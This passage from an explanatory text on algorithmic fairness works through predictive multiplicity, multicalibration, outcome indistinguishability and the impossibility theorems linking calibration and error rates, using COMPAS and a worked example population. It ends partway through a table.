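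The average of 0.39 may overstate the problem a doctor faces, because all the test patients came from Leuven, so she would have a reason to prefer a model trained there to one from Rome or Malmö. It is probably too low in other respects, because every model used the same six features and these tumors are easier to classify than many medical conditions.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same people. In the ovarian study, the average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, much the same as when only the sample varied, so this usual measure of performance barely showed the disagreement. In the worked example, a system that uses only jobs and one that uses only age have the same Brier score, 0.15, for the 800 people. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25,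 and each system flags 400 people, of whom 120 are positive. But the systems make opposite decisions about 400 of the 800 people.

A 25-year-old with a job could fairly complain that he is flagged only because the court bought the system that uses age. The court can't answer him by citing its system's accuracy, since the other system is just as accurate. Barreñada and colleagues think that a benefit to patients as a whole is enough to justify using a model, even when an equally useful one would treat some of them differently. They add that predictions should inform care and not dictate it. The overall benefit justifies the hospital's policy, but it doesn't give the patient a reason for her own result. Creel and Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that an arbitrary decision by one institution need not be wrong in itself. They are more worried about many institutions using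 the same system, because it can then shut the same people out of every opportunity.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* instead treats the disagreement as evidence of error. For the 200 people under 30 with jobs, one system predicts 0.1 and the other 0.3, but the actual rate is 0.2, so correcting both predictions improves both systems. The paper proves that two parties with access to the same data can repeat such corrections until their models nearly agree about nearly everyone. In the example, correcting the predictions for this group and for the 200 older people without jobs makes the two systems agree about everyone and lowers each Brier score from 0.15 to 0.145. But both systems remain wrong about the groups on which they agreed from the start. They predict 0.1 for older people with jobs, none of whom is positive, and 0.3 for younger people without jobs, whose rate is 0.4.

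When two models tie in accuracy, both can often be improved, and a developer who stops at the tie has made an avoidable choice. Correcting the models requires enough shared data to measure the actual outcome rate among the people on whom they disagree. This can't settle disagreements caused by hospitals treating different patients or defining a measurement differently. The parties may also agree on a probability of 0.2 for a group that a feature missing from their data would split into people at higher and lower risk.

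### Calibration for race and sex but not both

A system can pass a check for each of two groupings and fail for their combination. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, gives an example with seven people. One white man scores 0 and is negative. The other six all score 2/3:

| People who score 2/3 | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 of 2 positive | 1 of 1 positive | 2 of 3 |
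| Women | 1 of 1 positive | 1 of 2 positive | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

The score is calibrated for men, women, Black people and white people. But every Black woman is positive, so a score of 2/3 is too low for Black women and too high for Black men and white women. The result doesn't depend on the small number of people, since replacing each person with 100 similar people leaves all the rates the same. Stewart shows that equal error rates can fail in the same way.

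He compares this with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to explain intersectionality, the way disadvantages can combine. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in layoffs based on seniority. The court let the plaintiffs claim discrimination by race or by sex, but not by the two together. It noted that the company had hired women before 1964, although none of them were Black.

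Checking calibration for combinations of traits is safer than checking each trait separately. If a score is calibrated for Black women and for Black men, it must be calibrated for Black people as a whole. For example, if the predicted outcome occurs for two-thirds of the women and two-thirds of the men who score 2/3, it occurs for two-thirds of them combined. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to measure a rate.

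A developer also cannot protect every conceivable group. Stewart proves that a score calibrated for all possible groupings must be perfect. One of those groupings puts a single person in a group of her own. The share of positives in that group is 0 or 1, so her score must equal her actual outcome. Allowing a small error barely helps, because if calibration may be off by 0.05, every score must still lie within 0.05 of the actual outcome.

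### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, a standard between calibration for a few broad groups and calibration for every possible group. It requires calibration within every group that a chosen kind of simple computation can identify from the recorded features, such as every group defined by a combination of four features. The groups may overlap and need not involve race or sex. The developer sets the minimum group size, as a share γ of the population, and the tolerated error α. Within each group, the share of positives at each score must be within α of that score, except at scores that very few people receive.

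The training method repeats a simple correction:

1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Search for a group in which the people with some score have a clearly different outcome rate.
3. Move their scores to that rate.
4. Stop when no such group remains.

Suppose the 800 people all start with a score of 0.2. Checking by employment moves half of them to 0.1 and half to 0.3. Checking by age then shows that people under 30 who score 0.1 have an actual rate of 0.2, and those who score 0.3 have a rate of 0.4. Correcting these scores, and those of the older people, produces the four rates in the table. The process has to end, because moving a share w of the population by a distance d to its actual rate lowers the Brier score by w × d², and the Brier score can't fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any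 system has a multicalibrated counterpart whose squared error is at most 6α higher.

Their bound on the number of training cases is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Adding groups requires relatively few extra cases. A hundred yes-or-no features give about 63 million combinations of four, and covering them all takes only 2.6 times as many cases as covering 1,000 groups. Greater precision requires many more cases, since halving α multiplies the bound by 45. Halving the smallest group size multiplies it by 2.8. Computing time is also an obstacle, because the general method has to search through the groups one by one.

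Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups that the data can identify. If a bank's records don't distinguish reliable borrowers in a poor neighborhood from their neighbors, a multicalibrated system can give them all the same low score.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the list of groups with a list of tests. Imagine a medical board that audits a system for predicting five-year survival. It receives a patient's file with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the system's score, so that a patient with a score of 0.7 "survives" with probability 0.7. The board applies a test that answers yes or no. The system passes if, for every test on the list,

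|P(yes with real outcomes) − P(yes with simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

For example, a test might count the people who have no job and are positive. If all 800 people in the worked example score 0.2, the simulation produces 80 such cases (10 percent), but in reality there are 120 (15 percent). This gap of five percentage points shows that the system is wrong. Scores of 0.3 for people without jobs and 0.1 for everyone else pass this test but fail a similar one for people under 30.

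Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for the board:

- With only files and outcomes, its tests amount to checking whether the average score is right in each group.
- If it also sees each patient's score, the standard is essentially multicalibration.
- It may be able to ask for the scores of other patients it chooses, including invented ones.
- It may be able to read the system's code.

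The last two levels allow much stronger tests and can be far harder to satisfy. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, in some cases no efficient system can pass even fairly simple tests of this kind. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of courtroom risk scores should at least be able to query the system, since queries can reveal faults that don't show up in a file of past scores.

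A system that passes every feasible test may still be wrong about every individual. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but the pattern is too complex for any feasible computation to detect. A system that gives everyone a score of 0.5 will pass, because no feasible test can distinguish its simulated outcomes from the real ones. Yet every patient's score is off by 0.5, and neither the board nor the patient can find this out.

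## Group fairness criteria and the proofs that they conflict

Anyone with the records can compare how a system treats groups, even though nobody can check one person's score against that person's true risk. The COMPAS dispute was about such comparisons. Researchers have defined dozens of them, and the best known fall into three families, depending on whether they compare everyone in each group, people with the same outcome, or people with the same score.

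### What each criterion requires

Statistical parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group or, for scores, to give each group the same average. The rationale is that groups should receive benefits and burdens in proportion to their size. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this suitable for hiring and college admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, points out that even a perfect predictor violates statistical parity when base rates differ. In the worked population, a court that flagged exactly the people who turn out positive would flag 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B.

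Equal error rates require that people with the same outcome face the same risk of error, whatever their group. For example, people who will not be arrested again should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version for scores, called balance. It requires that negatives, here the people who will not be arrested again, have the same average score in both groups, and that positives do too. If one group's negatives score higher, they argue, those people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

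Calibration within groups compares people who have the same score, and equal positive predictive value compares people who were flagged as high risk. If a score of 0.7 meant an 80 percent risk in one racial group and 60 percent in another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% |
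| Average score | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 8.6% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 53.3% |
| Average score of negatives | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Average score of positives | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| Share positive among those who score 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

The population in the worked example passes only the tests in the last two rows. When there are just two scores, a system that passes one of those tests usually passes the other, but Chouldechova notes that a calibrated system can have unequal predictive values. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9. If 80 of every 100 flagged people in one group score 0.6, the predictive value for that group is 66 percent. If 80 of every 100 in the other group score 0.9, its predictive value is 84 percent.

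Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, find that the literature uses "equalized odds" for three conditions: equal average scores across groups within each outcome, equal error rates across groups at a threshold, and the same distribution of scores across groups within each outcome. Only the third guarantees the other two. For example, one group's two positives might score 1/3 and 2/3 while another group's only positive scores 1/2. The averages match, but a threshold of 0.4 misses half the positives in the first group and none in the second.

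### An identity linking the error rates

Chouldechova showed with a short formula why the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could not both be satisfied. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The system flags (1 − FNR) × pN positives and FPR × (1 − p)N negatives. The number of flagged negatives for each flagged positive is therefore

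FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p].

By the definition of the predictive value, this ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.84 = 0.36. For group B it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.467 = 0.086. Both match the table.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal. Their false positive rates must then be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of being positive. These odds are 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so A's false positive rate would have to be 2.3 times B's. For a tool that catches at least some positives, the only exception is a predictive value of 100 percent, which means neither group has false positives.

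In the Broward County records, the base rates of 51 and 39 percent imply a ratio of about 1.6. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of 1.9 because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black recidivists (72 percent) than of white recidivists (52 percent). Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants only partly offset this. The identity also explains why a gap remained when ProPublica and its critics counted only high scores as flags.

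A more accurate tool has a smaller percentage-point gap between the groups' false positive rates. With a predictive value of 95 percent and a false negative rate of 10 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 4.7 percent in A and 2.0 percent in B. People without the predicted outcome would still be 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged in A as in B.

### The impossibility theorem

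Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. Calibration within groups, balance for positives, and balance for negatives can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

The proof starts from the fact that calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. Among people who score 0.7, 70 percent are positive, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. The same is true at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to its number of positives. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives the average score and the base rate, which are therefore equal.

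Now let y be the average score of the group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. Positives make up a share p of the group, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p.

Rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

In A this means x = 1 − y, which fits the table's values of 0.38 and 0.62. In B it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y), which fits 0.24 and 0.43. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, but 1 − y and 3/7 × (1 − y) are equal only when y = 1, which makes x = 0. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must then score exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

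If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the three conditions no longer conflict. Giving everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three, though a judge couldn't use that score to tell who is more dangerous.

The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced. They may depend on group membership or partly on chance, and the result holds even if the developer knows the exact outcome rate for every combination of features. It therefore applies to people as well as software. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024) attributes the conflict to "the very act of predicting risk". A judge who never states a probability still divides defendants into those she jails and those she releases. The identity for error rates applies to that division, so replacing COMPAS with unaided judges would not remove the conflict.

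The theorem also doesn't justify every disparity, because it shows only that some gap must exist, not that a gap of a particular size was unavoidable. A carelessly designed or biased system can do badly on all three standards at once.

#### Approximate fairness

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If a system violates each condition by at most a small amount ε, then either the base rates nearly match or the predictions are nearly perfect, and the approximation becomes exact as ε approaches zero.

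Suppose the scores are exactly calibrated, and the groups' average scores may differ by up to 0.05 among positives and by up to 0.05 among negatives. The equations for A and B then require positives to score at least 0.875 on average in A and 0.825 in B. Their actual averages are 0.62 and 0.43, so only a far better predictor could stay within this tolerance.

### Other conflicts

Miconi added a third measure, the number of people flagged divided by the number who are actually positive. It shows how harsh a system is relative to a group's real outcomes, and a perfect predictor scores 1 in every group. The ratio is 600/500 = 1.2 in group A and 200/300 = 0.67 in group B. COMPAS flagged 58.8 percent of Black defendants and 34.8 percent of white defendants, and dividing these shares by the base rates gives ratios of 1.14 and 0.88.

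This ratio equals

(1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p)/p.

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the last term differs unless there are no false positives. Miconi used similar steps to show that, when base rates differ, a fallible predictor that doesn't flag everyone or no one can equalize at most one of these across groups: the error rates, the predictive values of both flags and non-flags, or the harshness ratio. The share of positives caught, the predictive value of a flag, and the harshness ratio can still all match if the false positive rates are allowed to differ, because the first is the product of the other two.

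Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates when base rates differ. A calibrated system gives each group an average score equal to its base rate, so the average scores differ too. Equal error rates lead to unequal flagging. If the base rate is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, a court that flags 70 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives in both groups flags 45 percent of A and 35 percent of B. The two shares would match only if the court flagged positives and negatives at the same rate, and then the flags would carry no information.

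#### Finite lists of criteria

Testing researchers had found conflicts between definitions of fairness by the 1970s, and later work has added many more. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove the broader result that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair, even when base rates are equal.

The criteria they consider compare the average of some quantity across groups, such as the share of people who score above 0.5. Each criterion can detect only certain differences in the data. Suppose half of each group scores above 0.5, but those people all score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other. A test at 0.5 shows no gap, while a test at 0.8 shows a large one. Using both tests can still miss differences between 0.5 and 0.8, and any finite list of tests leaves similar gaps. The general proof treats the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a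 space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction, so an arrow at right angles to all those directions passes every test.

Checking every possible threshold closes these gaps, but it brings back the older impossibility results. Between the two extremes, Matsui Smola and Smola show that if a calibrated score passes the m most informative tests for equal error rates, its average distance from the actual outcomes is at most

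1 / [√(m + 1) × difference in base rates].

For A and B, 99 such tests would limit the average distance to 0.5. With 24 tests or fewer, the limit is 1 or more, which rules nothing out.

The theorem matters less for an auditor with a narrow question. For a yes-or-no flag, they can test statistical parity with one comparison and equal error rates with two. In the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria left a difference too small to measure. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' features could also violate a further criterion, even if that difference has no bearing on the decision. The theorem is better evidence against calling an algorithm "certified fair" than against checking a few criteria that people have reasons to care about.

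### Tolerating small gaps

Few institutions need the rates to be exactly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. When the groups had to match exactly on all three measures, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When the groups could differ by up to ten points on each measure, there were 199,314. With a five-point limit, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

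Even with base rates exactly 20 points apart, it is arithmetically possible for A and B to have similar error rates and predictive values. If a tool caught 70 percent of A's positives with a false positive rate of 10 percent, and 75 percent of B's with a rate of 5 percent, the predictive values would be 87.5 and 86.5 percent, and no gap would exceed five points. But no use of the scores 0.7 and 0.2 could produce these results.

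Bell and colleagues then looked for real cases in five datasets. For each task, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select that kept all three gaps small without reducing the predictive value. The last column shows how large a share of the population could be selected:

| Task and groups | Base rates | Workable share selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | Any size |
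| Diabetes risk, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian language test, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |
| German test, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |

A small difference in base rates isn't always enough. The Ukrainian test failed with a difference of only 6.4 points because the identity depends on the odds, which differ between the two groups by a factor of about 2.7. For employment, the odds differ by a factor of only 1.2. Comparing combinations of race and sex makes the task harder, since the largest difference in base rates between combined groups is at least as big as the difference between the races or the sexes alone.

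The search used the actual outcomes, which a developer doesn't have when making predictions. So it shows that a suitable selection exists but doesn't show that any model could find it from the features.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be too easy to meet. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people often helps to meet it. Suppose a court in the worked population flags only a random tenth of the people who score 0.7, which is 60 in A and 20 in B. The false positive rate is 3.6 percent in A and 0.9 percent in B, the false negative rates are 91.6 and 95.3 percent, and the predictive value is 70 percent in both. All the gaps between the groups are under five points. But a negative in A is still about four times as likely to be flagged as a negative in B, and the court misses 744 of the 800 positives.

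### Calibrated scores with equal errors in the decision

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the two criteria at different stages. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be calibrated, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions made by applying a threshold to that score.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post on these definitions, gives a small example. The first group has 40 positives and 10 negatives, and the second has 10 positives and 40 negatives. A test flags every positive and 20 percent of the negatives in each group, so the error rates are equal. Of the people it flags, 40 of 42 are positive in the first group and 10 of 18 in the second. If flagged people score 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, and everyone else scores 0, the scores are calibrated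 within each group, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the flags. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average score for positives is 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. It doesn't contradict Chouldechova's identity either, because the predictive values are unequal.

Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when this is possible. With a threshold t, calibrated scores can produce a given set of flags only if, in each group, at least a share t of flagged people are positive and less than a share t of unflagged people are. If the error rates are equal, these conditions become

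(1 − FNR)/FPR ≥ t / [(1 − t) × odds in the lower-risk group]

and

(1 − FPR)/FNR > (1 − t) × odds in the higher-risk group / t.

For A and B with t = 0.5, the court must therefore flag positives at least 7/3 times as often as negatives. The scores allow this, but only just, since the ratio in A is exactly 7/3 when the court flags only people who score 0.7. The solution with the fewest mistakes gives both groups a false positive rate of 23.8 percent and a false negative rate of 44.4 percent:

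- In A, the court flags about 397 of the 600 people who score 0.7, chosen by lottery. They keep a score of 0.7, and everyone else in A now scores 0.37.
- In B, it flags all 200 people who score 0.7 and about 133 of the 800 who score 0.2, also chosen by lottery. These 333 people now score 0.5, and the rest still score 0.2.

The new scores are calibrated, but they hide information the court had. About 133 people in B with a 20 percent risk are flagged, while about 203 people in A with a 70 percent risk are not. Total mistakes rise from 480 to about 641. The arrangement also depends on everyone using the same threshold. A court that raised it to 0.6 would flag the same 397 people in A and nobody in B. Raghavan adds that the human decision-maker must only apply the threshold, which courts may not allow.

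With better features, the method loses less accuracy and works in more cases. Reich and Vijaykumar used it to remove the error gap in the COMPAS data while keeping the scores calibrated. They also tested a looser version on survey data on who could pay their bills, requiring only that creditworthy people with more and less education have the same chance of a loan. Both groups had a 73 percent chance, compared with 80 and 66 percent under the most accurate model. When they left sensitive features out of the model, a common approach to fairness, the chances fell to 60 and 52 percent and the lender's losses were higher.

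A system can also decline to decide some cases. It might rule on 600 people from each group, 200 who score 0.7 and 400 who score 0.2. The two sets of 600 would have the same base rate, and the system would meet every criterion on those 1,200 people. But a judge would then have to decide the remaining cases, which are 400 people from A who all score 0.7 and 400 from B who all score 0.2. As Raghavan notes, the theorem still applies to the process as a whole.

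### Weaker forms of calibration

Some philosophers keep equal error rates and ask how much of calibration can survive. Nielsen and Stewart discuss two weaker conditions that turn out not to help much. Predictive equity requires a score to mean the same risk in each group, though not necessarily the risk it states. For yes-or-no predictions, it is compatible with equal error rates only if base rates are equal or the predictions are all right or all wrong. Base rate tracking, which Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, requires the average score to exceed the base rate by the same amount in each group. If positives average y and negatives average x in both groups, that excess is

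p × y + (1 − p) × x − p = x + p × (y − x − 1).

It can be the same at two different base rates only if y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction.

Nielsen and Stewart therefore propose a weaker condition called spanning, which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. This rules out a system that gives every member of a group with a 25 percent base rate a score above 0.25. Spanning is compatible with equal error rates. In the lottery above, the court could give 0.7 to everyone it flags and 0.2 to everyone else. The base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 lie between those scores. Positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do negatives. But a score of 0.7 would then mean a 70 percent risk in A and a 50 percent risk in B, so a judge could no longer assume that the score equals the risk.

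The condition is weak, since one low score and one high score can satisfy it for a whole group. Nielsen and Stewart accept this and offer spanning as one necessary condition among others. To the worry that it could be gamed, they reply that nobody can guarantee both spanning and equal error rates without knowing who is positive. That is true of an exact guarantee, but in large groups assigning scores by coin toss comes very close to one. If a system gives each person 0 or 1 at random, about half the positives and half the negatives in each group score 1, and every base rate lies between the two scores. Spanning shows that the theorem depends on how strong the calibration condition is, but it preserves little of what makes a calibrated score useful.

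### Behavior that responds to the rule

The proofs take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases in which people choose their behavior with the rule in mind, such as whether to pay their taxes. A positive in their model is someone who complies, and a flag is a favorable decision, such as no audit. If the favorable decision is worth r to a person and complying costs her c, she complies when

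c ≤ r × (share of compliers flagged − share of non-compliers flagged).

An institution can first equalize the error rates, partly by randomizing, and then adjust r until the same share of each group complies. The base rates are then equal, so equal error rates also produce equal predictive values.

Equalizing compliance across groups often requires different stakes for each group. Suppose the institution flags 80 percent of compliers and 30 percent of non-compliers in both groups, and that the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. If r is 2, everyone with a cost of 1 or less complies, which is 84 percent of X but only 50 percent of Y. To bring Y up to 84 percent, the institution must raise r to 4 for that group. It could do so with a larger reward or a larger fine, but the fine would fall on the people who find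 compliance hardest.

Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when costs are systematically higher in one group, as in this example. When the two cost distributions cross at a cost of zero or more, the institution can equalize error rates, predictive values and stakes without discouraging compliance. For instance, if costs average 1 in both groups but vary more in Y, setting r to 2 leads half of each group to comply.

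To find the right stakes, an institution would need to know a good deal about how hard it is for people to change their behavior, and people would need to understand the rule well enough to respond to it. Incentives also can't change what has already happened, such as a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

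## What fairness costs in accuracy

As a matter of logic, adding a fairness requirement to a given system can't raise its best possible accuracy. People who say that fairness reduces accuracy may mean this, but they may also mean that more accurate systems tend to be less fair, which is often false.

### The price of a requirement

Suppose a court picks, from all the rules it could apply to a set of scores, the one that makes the fewest mistakes. If it then excludes rules whose error rates differ between groups and picks again, the new rule can't make fewer mistakes than the first, though it can match it if the first already had equal error rates. This holds only when the court counts mistakes on the same cases both times. On new cases the restricted rule may do better, because the unrestricted one may have fitted chance patterns in the old data or biases in the old records.

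The table shows the fewest mistakes a court could make in the example population under each requirement. Misses and false alarms count equally, and the court may choose by lottery among people with the same score.

| Requirement | Cheapest way to meet it | Mistakes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flag everyone who scores 0.7 | 480 | 76% |
| Same false negative rate | Flag 333 of A's 600 high scorers and all 200 of B's | 587 | 70.7% |
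| Same false positive rate | Flag all high scorers and 240 of B's low scorers | 624 | 68.8% |
| Same share flagged | Flag 200 high scorers in each group | 640 | 68% |
| Both error rates the same | Flag 397 of A's high scorers, all of B's, and 133 of B's low scorers | 641 | 67.9% |

The last row shows the lottery from the previous section. It gives both groups a false positive rate of 23.8 percent and a false negative rate of 44.4 percent, but flagged members of A have a higher risk on average than flagged members of B.

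The most accurate way to equalize only the false positive rates does not help group A. It leaves A's rate at 36 percent and raises B's from 8.6 to 36 percent by flagging 240 people in B who have a 20 percent risk. Lowering A's rate to 8.6 percent would mean not flagging 457 people in A who have a 70 percent risk, for a total of 663 mistakes. A court that wants fewer false positives in A has to ask for that directly, because a rule that only requires equal rates can be met by raising B's.

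### Adjusting a finished score

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave a general method for finding the cheapest rule with equal error rates:

1. For each group, plot the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged, at every possible threshold.
2. Join the points with straight lines. A court can reach any point on a line by choosing at random between two thresholds.
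3. Keep only the combinations that lie on or below every group's line, since these are the ones that all the groups can have.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest total cost of mistakes.

In the worked example, A's line rises from zero to the point where the court flags 36 percent of negatives and 84 percent of positives. B's line rises more steeply, to 8.6 percent of negatives and 46.7 percent of positives, and then flattens. The lines cross where the court flags 23.8 percent of negatives and 55.6 percent of positives. Of the rules that give A and B the same error rates, the one at this point loses the least accuracy.

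At any false positive rate, the group with the lower line limits the true positive rate the court can achieve for both groups. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a lender or court that wants better results must improve its predictions for the group it predicts worst, for example by collecting more relevant features. The institution therefore bears more of the burden of poor prediction.

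The method needs only each person's score and group, so a developer can apply it without retraining the system. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true outcome rate for people with the same features and group, the method's rule has the lowest expected loss of any rule with equal error rates, including rules that use all the features. If the score is only close to the true rate, the extra loss is limited by how far the score's error rates differ from those of the ideal score.

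They also propose a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment only among people with the favorable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. For a court, the favorable outcome is no new arrest, so the standard would require equal false positive rates. When scores vary continuously, an institution can meet this standard with a fixed threshold for each group, without a lottery.

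The method doesn't take into account why error rates differ. One lender might lower people's scores because of the language they speak at home, which is a stand-in for ethnicity. Another might use income, which affects repayment directly but also differs between ethnic groups. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which scores, outcomes and group memberships have exactly the same statistical pattern at both lenders. The method would make the same adjustment for both, although it would remove ethnic profiling at the first lender and compensate for a difference in income at the second.

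### The argument for one threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that a court should hold everyone to the same threshold. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and each detention as a cost of c. By the same reasoning as the earlier threshold rule, the court should then detain everyone whose risk is above c, regardless of group.

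If the court must also equalize detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule generally has a different threshold for each group. The proof for false positive rates works by swapping people within a group. Suppose the court detains 30 people who score 0.2 and releases 80 who score 0.7. Each set contains 24 negatives. If the court swaps them, the false positive rate stays the same, but the court now detains 56 positives instead of 6. It can repeat such swaps until everyone it detains in that group has a higher risk than everyone it releases.

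With separate thresholds, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. The court would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a single threshold fair in one important sense, because it applies the same standard to each individual. A single threshold also prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions.

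They estimated the cost of departing from it with the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They built their own model of violent re-offending, without race as a feature, and assumed that the court would detain 30 percent of defendants:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Same share detained in each race | 17% | 9% |
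| Same false positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Same share detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold, however, detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who committed no violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

The worked example overstates how much accuracy is lost to fairness. If its court flagged 800 people and equalized the false positive rates, misses would rise by a third, from 240 to 319. The increase is this large because the example has only two scores, so the court has to replace people at 0.7 with people at 0.2. In Broward County, a court could replace people just above the threshold with others just below it.

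#### Unequal errors with equal base rates

A single threshold can produce unequal error rates even when the groups have the same base rate. Suppose the scores are calibrated, everyone in group C scores 0.4, and half of group D scores 0.1 while the other half scores 0.7. Then 40 percent of each group is positive. A threshold of 0.5 flags nobody in C and half of D, so the false positive rate is zero in C and 25 percent in D. Because error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on the threshold, Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard them as poor evidence about whether a decision-maker applied different standards.

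#### What a single threshold can conceal

Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show that a single threshold doesn't guarantee fair treatment. In their example, 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants re-offend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30 percent. An official who wants to release every white defendant gives Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent but gives every white defendant a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The argument for one threshold therefore holds only if the scores make good use of the available information about every group.

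The calculation also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. If a week in jail would make one defendant lose a job and another lose nothing, the same reasoning supports a higher threshold for detaining the first. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects, such as what a high detention rate does to a neighborhood.

In a later survey, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against fairness requirements of this kind. They consider a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, and prove that several popular fairness definitions almost always lead to an admissions policy that does worse on both preparation and diversity than another available policy. They recommend deciding which outcomes matter and designing the policy to achieve them. Legislators have nevertheless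 shown interest in formal requirements. A 2019 Idaho bill that never passed would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

### Why better predictions can be fairer

The costs so far come from constraining a system whose scores stay the same. A better system can improve accuracy and fairness together. Suppose new features let the court give everyone in the worked example a score of 0.9 or 0.1, again calibrated in both groups, and 500 people in A and 250 in B score 0.9. The hit rate rises from 76 to 90 percent. The false positive rates fall to 10 percent in A and 3.6 percent in B, which reduces the gap from 27 percentage points to 6. The gap in false negative rates falls from 37 points to 15.

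Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove an equation that explains this pattern. It applies to any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if it isn't calibrated within each group:

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = Brier score × gap in group share.

The terms have these meanings:

- Miscalibration compares people with the same score. It is the share of positives in A minus the share of positives in B.
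- Imbalance compares people with the same outcome. It is the average score in A minus the average score in B, calculated separately for positives and negatives.
- The weight on each difference is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by A's share and B's share of those people.
- The gap in group share is A's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives.

In the worked population, A has 500 of the 800 positives and 500 of the 1,200 negatives, so its shares are 0.625 and 0.4167:

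| | Difference, A minus B | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of positives | 0.62 − 0.433 = 0.187 | 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.0938 | 0.0175 |
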